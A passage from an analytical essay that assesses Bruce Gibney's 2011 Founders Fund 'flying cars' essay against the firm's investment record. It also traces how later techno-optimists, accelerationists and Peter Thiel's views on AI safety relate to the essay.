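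The result also depends on the assumed 5% chance of success, which is generous. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, found that only 0.4% of more than 21,000 venture investments from 2004 to 2013 returned at least fifty times the money. Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by looking at a start-up, but at 2% the bold fund's average return falls to 1.2 times, no better than the modest fund's, and it loses everything 67% of the time.

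Brian Singerman, who spent 17 years at Founders Fund, says in Sourcery's June 2026 interview *If SpaceX Didn't Work, Founders Fund Wouldn't Exist* that even a venture fund returning three times its money over ten to twelve years probably does worse than an index fund. His claim holds for the recent past, since the S&P 500 nearly quadrupled in the ten years to the end of 2025, counting dividends.

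### Real and fake technology

Gibney's advice requires investors to recognise real technology. He contrasts Concorde with Pong, an early video game, and Intel with Pets.com, an online pet shop that went bankrupt in 2000. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Pong made a lot of money and started whole industries, while Concorde consumed government subsidies for decades and led nowhere. Pong's maker, Atari, was also among the first investments of Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful venture firms of the period Gibney admires.

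Concorde shows that technical difficulty is a poor predictor of profit. It does not refute him, because he also asks that a company's technology be extraordinarily valuable if it succeeds.

Pets.com is a weaker example than it looked in 2011. Chewy, founded that year, sells pet food online and now takes in more than $10 billion a year. The idea was sound, but Pets.com tried it before enough people shopped online and delivery was cheap. Even Webvan, the failed online grocer, led to some real technology. Mick Mountz, who had worked there, later founded the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012.

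Facebook and Amazon present the opposite difficulty. Gibney counts both as real technology because Facebook learned to manage huge numbers of connections and Amazon learned to recommend and deliver almost anything. These tasks became hard only once the companies had millions of customers. In 2004 Facebook was a student directory, and one admirer of the essay on Hacker News admitted that nobody could have presented it as world-changing then. An investor applying Gibney's test at the time might well have turned Facebook down.

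Gibney rated the Internet highly, even though the slogan mocks Twitter. He was annoyed by investors who declared the Internet dead while buying shares in the same few consumer websites and their imitators.

### What Founders Fund bought

The charge of hypocrisy was based on the firm's investments in 22 consumer Internet companies. Another critic in the 2011 thread said these made up two-thirds of the portfolio and that the essay criticised "exactly the kinds of companies" the firm had funded. A founder whose earlier start-up the firm had backed replied that these companies had often been more ambitious than their results suggested. Slide, known for the trivial widgets it supplied to social networks, had meant to use them to collect data for predicting people's behaviour. But if ambitions like that are enough, almost any website could be said to be working on a hard problem.

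Gibney's defence of the Internet partly answers the charge, since his argument does not rule out Facebook or Spotify. But he wrote that "substantially all" of the firm's capital should go to companies with audacious aims, and a list that included Gowalla, a location-sharing app, did not meet that standard.

SpaceX is the firm's best evidence that backing hard technical problems pays. Founders Fund invested $20 million in August 2008, days after the company's third rocket failed. The firm kept buying shares and spent about $600 million in all. When SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share, the firm's stake of about 3% was worth more than $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Founders Fund put $600M into SpaceX* (2026). That is more than eighty times what the firm paid, though the figures come from Bloomberg's reporting and the firm has not confirmed them.

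The shares later climbed above $200 and fell back, closing at $132.01 on 4 December (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*). By then Thiel and his funds held 113 million fewer shares than in June, a drop of 26.4% (Dobler, 2026, *Thiel hält 113 Millionen SpaceX-Aktien weniger*). They would therefore still have held about 315 million, worth roughly $42 billion. They may have sold the other 113 million or distributed them to the funds' investors, as venture firms often do.

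Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, is the firm's largest investment by money spent. By mid-2025 Founders Fund had invested $1.4 billion and held a stake valued at $5.3 billion, according to *No Rivals*, a history of the firm (Gabriele, 2025). Trae Stephens, a partner, had met more than a hundred defence start-ups without finding one he wanted to back, so he helped to start Anduril in 2017. He succeeded by going against Gibney's view that entrepreneurs often know better than investors what might become valuable. The firm later helped to start Varda, which manufactures materials in orbit, and General Matter, a nuclear fuel company.

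Biotechnology investments did worse. Halcyon Molecular, which defenders cited in 2011, planned to read DNA with electron microscopes and closed in 2012. Other companies made sequencing cheap with different methods. Halcyon's investors lost their money even though the company had chosen an important and solvable problem.

Stemcentrx, which worked on cancer drugs, had the reverse outcome. Singerman says he knew nothing about biotechnology and backed the company because of its chief executive, according to Bao Yilong's fuller account of the interview on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The drug maker AbbVie bought Stemcentrx in 2016 for $5.8 billion and agreed to pay more if its drugs succeeded. The main drug failed, and AbbVie wrote off about $5 billion. Because Founders Fund sold in time, it made a large profit on a technology that did not work, although Gibney had said real technology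 made timing much less important.

Many of the other successes were Internet and software companies. Sourcery lists seven large investments that Singerman worked on. Airbnb, the payments company Stripe and the lender Affirm are Internet businesses, and Palantir sells software. Only SpaceX, Anduril and Stemcentrx make physical products.

### The firm's record in artificial intelligence

Gibney's claim that AI was "relatively poorly funded" has held up better than most in the essay. The firm had already begun to back AI companies. The founder who defended it on Hacker News was starting Vicarious, which aimed to build human-like AI, and wrote that other investors had laughed at him. Founders Fund was also one of the first backers of DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010.

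Being early in the right field did not guarantee a great return. Vicarious raised about $250 million but never came close to its goal, and in 2022 it sold most of its business for about $100 million to a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. DeepMind succeeded, but Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's investors made a good profit on the sale but had no share in its later success.

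Founders Fund returned to the field once it was popular and expensive. It was one of several firms that bought OpenAI shares in 2023, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. In February 2026 it helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion. Both investments clearly fail Gibney's test of unpopularity, though they may still turn out to be excellent.

### What one enormous winner can prove

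SpaceX fits Gibney's description of a promising company almost perfectly. In 2008 it was unpopular, hard for an outsider to assess, and had no working rocket. Scott Nolan, an early SpaceX engineer who became a partner at Founders Fund, said in Axios' *Founders Fund partner talks SpaceX* (2026) that he would have made the investment based on what people knew at the time, and that he had been extremely confident. His technical knowledge makes this more credible, but he was speaking as a partner shortly before the firm made a fortune.

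One success is weak evidence for a strategy that depends on rare successes. In the invented example, a fund with a 5% chance of a winner on each investment finds at least one 64% of the time, and a fund with a 2% chance does so 33% of the time. Finding a winner should therefore only about double the odds that a fund has the better strategy. The size of the win adds little evidence, because nobody in 2008 could have foreseen a company worth $1.8 trillion.

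Other investors also did very well from SpaceX without taking the risk that Gibney recommends. Google invested about $900 million in January 2015, when the Falcon 9 had been flying for more than four years. Malik (2026) estimates that its stake has grown about 130-fold, a higher multiple than Founders Fund's on its total investment. Sequoia first invested in 2019, and Bao's report on the flotation puts its stake at more than $20 billion, about ten times what it paid. Founders Fund's first $20 million must have grown far more than either stake, but it invested most of its money later, when the rockets already worked.

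SpaceX's value comes from Starlink, its satellite Internet service, as well as from rockets. Singerman says the partners always regarded Starlink as the real business and the launches as its foundation. SpaceX has also absorbed X, formerly Twitter, so the firm's bet on space now includes the social network whose 140-character posts the essay's tagline contrasted with flying cars.

Singerman's account of his method differs from Gibney's. He told Sourcery that "98%-plus" of each decision rested on the strength of the founder, and that nobody but Elon Musk could have built SpaceX. Founder strength explains more of the firm's record than hard technology does, because it also accounts for Airbnb and Stripe. But this explanation is hard to test, since the founders of successful companies nearly always look exceptional afterwards.

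He also says that Founders Fund would not exist if SpaceX had failed. That is probably an exaggeration, since the first investment was about a tenth of a $220 million fund that also held shares in other successful companies. To the extent that it is true, the firm is unrepresentative, because investors who lost everything on a similar bet are rarely interviewed about it. In 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop cargo flights to the space station, and Rocketplane Kistler went bankrupt in 2010.

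## What later techno-optimists and accelerationists took from the essay

Since 2011 many investors, writers and officials have complained that technology advances too slowly, and some have gone much further than Gibney. Their writings mix three positions. The stagnation critique holds that progress has been too slow and that people can choose to speed it up. Techno-optimism holds that technology is the main source of human welfare. Accelerationism holds that society should remove whatever slows technology down, especially AI.

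None of these positions implies the others. Someone can think that drug discovery has slowed and still want strict trials, and Postrel is optimistic about technology but disputes much of what Thiel says about the slowdown. Gibney agreed with the stagnation critique and was a mild techno-optimist. In the text on the Founders Fund site, he calls technology "the fundamental driver of growth in the industrialized world". But he was not an accelerationist, since he asks for no change in regulation apart from his complaint about the FDA, and he accepts that energy may cost more because its price has begun to reflect harms such as pollution.

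A citation of the essay would be the best evidence that Gibney influenced a later writer. A connection to Thiel is weaker evidence, because someone who worked with him had probably heard the argument, though not necessarily from Gibney. Repeating the essay's slogan is weaker still, because the slogan spread among people who had never read the essay. A similar argument proves very little, because others had made the same complaint before Gibney.

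According to The New Atlantis, Thiel told the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in October 2009 that American real wages had not risen since 1973. He called the financial crisis a technology crisis, arguing that loans are claims on future growth and the growth had not come. Anyone who got the stagnation thesis from Thiel could therefore have heard it almost two years before Gibney's essay appeared.

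### Andreessen's three essays

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, initially held a view opposed to Gibney's. Four weeks after Gibney's essay appeared, he argued in *Why Software Is Eating the World* (Andreessen, 2011) that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy. He wanted to rebut talk of a new stock market bubble, and he mentioned neither Gibney nor stagnation. His best evidence was that a customer's cost of running a basic Internet application had fallen from about $150,000 a month in 2000 to about $1,500 a month on Amazon's cloud in 2011.

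Andreessen and Gibney both defended Facebook and Amazon, but Andreessen also praised Groupon, which his firm partly owned. Gibney used Groupon as his example of an overpriced favourite. Andreessen probably knew the opposing case well, since he and Thiel both sat on Facebook's board.

By the first spring of the Covid-19 pandemic, Andreessen sounded much more like Gibney. In *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen (2020) asked where the supersonic aircraft and high-speed trains were, "and yes, the flying cars?" The "and yes" suggests that he expected readers to recognise the complaint. He may have borrowed the wording from the essay, but people had been joking about missing flying cars for decades.

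Gibney thought that neglected technologies had lacked steady funding, but Andreessen ruled out a shortage of money, pointing out that Congress had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package. He blamed inertia, a lack of desire, and regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules against newcomers. He was also alarmed that the country could not manage easy tasks, such as making enough masks and cotton swabs, whereas Gibney had complained that investors avoided hard problems.

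He still saw a large role for government. He challenged the left to show that the public sector could build better hospitals and housing, and suggested starting with ten new nuclear reactors. The Week's *Why can't America build things anymore?* called the piece a must-read among Washington policy experts within days.

Andreessen's tone changed again in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a creed of about 5,000 words, most of it in short statements beginning "We believe". The manifesto differs from Gibney's essay on nearly every point that matters for policy.

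| | Gibney, 2011 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | Venture investors who stopped taking technical risks | A six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology |
| The state | Little to say, apart from the FDA | Markets should lead, and central planning always fails |
| Risk | The chance that a product cannot be made to work | Excessive caution, which he thinks does more harm than technology |
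| AI | Promising and short of money | A "universal problem solver" that nobody should slow down |

Andreessen names stagnation as an enemy, but he does not consistently claim that it has happened. He writes that markets and invention have reinforced each other for hundreds of years, and that by 2019 they had produced the highest living standards in history. His main evidence of a slowdown is nuclear power, which he thinks was held back by the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prove a new technology safe before using it widely. He treats stagnation mostly as a threat, whereas Gibney treated it as a fact to explain.

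Andreessen writes that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He counts the people AI might save but not those it might kill, so his argument cannot persuade readers who are worried about the latter. Gibney never discusses whether AI could be dangerous.

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends. The list includes Postrel but not Thiel or Gibney, and the manifesto does not mention the essay. Its link to Gibney's essay therefore rests on people connected to both and a general resemblance.

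### Effective accelerationism and progress studies

Two of the patron saints are Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose anonymous owners helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The movement was partly a reaction against effective altruism, whose supporters gave heavily to AI safety. *Forbes* later identified the owner of the first account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

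Verdon and his allies argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours life and civilisations that become better at finding and using energy, and that people should therefore help the process along. The conclusion does not follow, because a tendency in nature doesn't oblige anyone to assist it. The argument also doesn't depend on a slowdown since 1970.

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, another of his "patron saints". Land is a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process escaping human control. Accelerationism therefore has separate origins, and e/acc only resembles Gibney's essay.

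Progress studies is closer to the essay. Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, proposed it in *The Atlantic* in 2019 as a field to study why progress happens and how to get more of it. Cowen had dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to Thiel and the economist Michael Mandel, and Thiel's Founders Fund had invested in Stripe.

The clearest citation also comes from this movement, though it is only of the slogan. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, opens his essay on technological stagnation with the flying cars line and credits it to Founders Fund. He says he doubted the stagnation thesis at first but changed his mind after studying the history of each industry.

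Stripe's publishing arm later reissued *Where Is My Flying Car?* by the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that flying cars were technically feasible and blames regulation, lawsuits and hostility to energy use for their absence. An Asia Times reviewer notes that Cowen and Crawford both recommended the book, and discusses it alongside the slogan, which he credits to Thiel. He responds to the slogan by saying that people have had "flying buses" all his life.

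### Defence investors and Washington

Gibney's five sectors do not include defence, which he mentions only in passing when he lists defeating terrorism among the ambitions of bold founders. But several people close to the firm later applied his argument to defence. Trae Stephens, a Founders Fund partner who co-founded Anduril, wrote *Choose Good Quests* (2022) with Markie Wagner, urging successful founders to take on hard problems that would improve the future if solved. Alexander Karp, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and runs it, argued with Nicholas Zamiska in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley had wasted its talent on consumer apps and should work on national defence.

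In 2022, Andreessen Horowitz set up American Dynamism, its own practice for defence, aerospace and manufacturing. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and rivalry with China had been growing for much longer, so investors had good reasons apart from Gibney's essay to invest in weapons companies. The rising value of SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril probably persuaded more of them than any essay did.

Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, echoed the essay more clearly than anyone else in government. He had worked at Clarium, the Thiel firm that once employed Gibney, and then served as Thiel's chief of staff. In a speech in Texas in April 2025, Kratsios said that passenger planes had become slower and that cars still did not fly. "Stagnation was a choice," he said, and he blamed the regulations that had built up since the 1970s. His connections to people at Founders Fund and his similar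 wording make a link likely, but he gives Thiel's diagnosis rather than Gibney's.

Vice President JD Vance, who once worked at Mithril, another Thiel investment firm, blamed cheap labour instead. At an Andreessen Horowitz conference in March 2025, he argued that companies had used offshoring and immigration as a substitute for innovation. Politicians can easily borrow the stagnation critique because they can choose whom to blame for the stagnation.

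### Thiel's money and AI safety

At the time of the essay, Thiel was also paying for research into the dangers of AI. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that wanted to ensure that machines smarter than people would be safe. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total donations of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation.

Thiel was probably the institute's largest donor in 2011, but the available figures don't confirm this. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax filings, attributes most of its revenue to Thiel and several other large donors. In 2007 he gave $125,000, barely more than Robert Zahra's $123,000. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute named Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as probably its two biggest endorsers.

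It is less clear that Thiel shared the institute's fears. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he wrote that Thiel's wish for faster innovation seemed to conflict with the belief that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. He suggested that Thiel might simply like the Summit or want to encourage ambitious technology.

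Thiel's 2009 talk supports that reading. He asked the audience which dangers worried them, and The New Atlantis reported that about 10% raised their hands for robots killing humans and 30% for the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman intelligence) taking too long. Thiel then said that the delay was perhaps the most dangerous possibility.

The institute changed too. In 2011 it hoped to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, the kind of audacious technical project that Gibney recommended. By 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling in *Time* for an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Thiel could support the institute's original plan and oppose a halt without changing his mind about stagnation.

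Thiel has since attacked AI caution directly. In his June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, he accepted that AI carried risks but argued that the usual remedy was a world government strong enough to monitor every computer, which might be worse than the danger. In lectures in San Francisco that autumn, according to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. He continued the attack in his Nashville lectures in 2026.

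This misdescribes Yudkowsky, who wants to stop one branch of computing, not all science. Many people who worry about AI want faster progress elsewhere. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times Thiel's total. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen, Buterin agreed that delaying most technologies does great harm but argued that AI is different because it could replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's statements but likewise objected to accelerating AI without regard for its dangers.

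Thiel's best answer is that restraint spreads from one technology to another. He thinks fear of nuclear weapons crippled nuclear power, though his evidence is poor. Biotechnology is a more encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and they agreed on safety rules the following year. Genentech, one of Gibney's favourite examples of bold investment, started in 1976. But those biologists were a small group with little money at stake, and a pause in AI would have to bind rival companies and governments.

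How much progress society loses by slowing one technology also depends on how much others are advancing. Thiel told Douthat that the alternative to AI was total stagnation, in which case slowing AI would mean giving up nearly all progress. Gibney listed five promising sectors, and a reader who accepts his list can support slowing one technology without giving up progress in the others. Thiel's firm has meanwhile invested in Anthropic, whose founders started it out of concern about AI's dangers.

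### Marinetti and the charge of self-interest

In *Flight of Fancy*, a *New Yorker* article about flying cars, Lewis-Kraus (2024) placed the Founders Fund essay in the same genre as the *Futurist Manifesto*, which the Italian poet F. T. Marinetti published in 1909 to celebrate speed and machines. Marinetti co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto* ten years later. Lewis-Kraus found the essay underwhelming as investment advice but wrote that readers had received it as "something of a spiritual treatise". He attributed both the essay and its slogan to Thiel.

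The comparison with Marinetti fits the slogan's reputation better than it fits Gibney's text. Gibney admires founders with a "near-messianic attitude", but he admits that he has no direct evidence for his method, which Marinetti would not have done. The comparison fits Andreessen very well, since he lists Marinetti as a patron saint and adapts one of his lines, replacing "poetry" with "technology" so that technology becomes "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

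Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is neither political nor utopian, but Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has good grounds, since the manifesto's list of enemies includes socialism and trust-and-safety work, which makes it political by any ordinary standard.

Critics also charge that investors' manifestos serve their investments. Andreessen's could do so without advertising particular companies, because lighter regulation would help most of what his firm owned. It never mentions cryptocurrency, for example, although the firm had launched a $4.5 billion crypto fund the year before, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz became a major backer of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict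 AI laws.

Gibney, by contrast, stood to gain mainly by attracting ambitious founders and investors to his firm. If rival investors had followed his advice, they would have bid up the shares he wanted to buy. Neither man's interest makes his argument wrong, but unlike Gibney, who asked investors to risk their own money, Andreessen asks the public to accept risks from which his firm may profit.

### Gibney's next explanation

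In *A Generation of Sociopaths* (2017), Gibney went on to blame a generation of voters, the baby boomers, for turning America's dynamism into stagnation. He defines them as Americans born between 1940 and 1964 and, according to KCUR's *One Author Argues 'Sociopathic' Baby Boomers Have Hurt America* (2017), describes them as deceitful, selfish, imprudent, remorseless and hostile. He told Doherty (2017), in *A venture capitalist on how boomers wrecked America*, that politicians had been seeking their favour since the 1970s by protecting their pensions and health care, and that Trump was in a way "the boomer id".

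Climate One's biography of Gibney says he began to examine the causes of America's decline in the 2011 essay. If so, he moved in the opposite direction from Andreessen. Gibney came to admire mid-twentieth-century public investment and wanted higher taxes to repair the damage that followed, while Andreessen was turning against the state.

Gibney's boomers can hardly have caused the slowdown in productivity growth that the book blames on them, though they may have prolonged it. Growth slowed around 1973, when the oldest of them were 33 and the youngest were nine. It also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, where American boomers could not vote.
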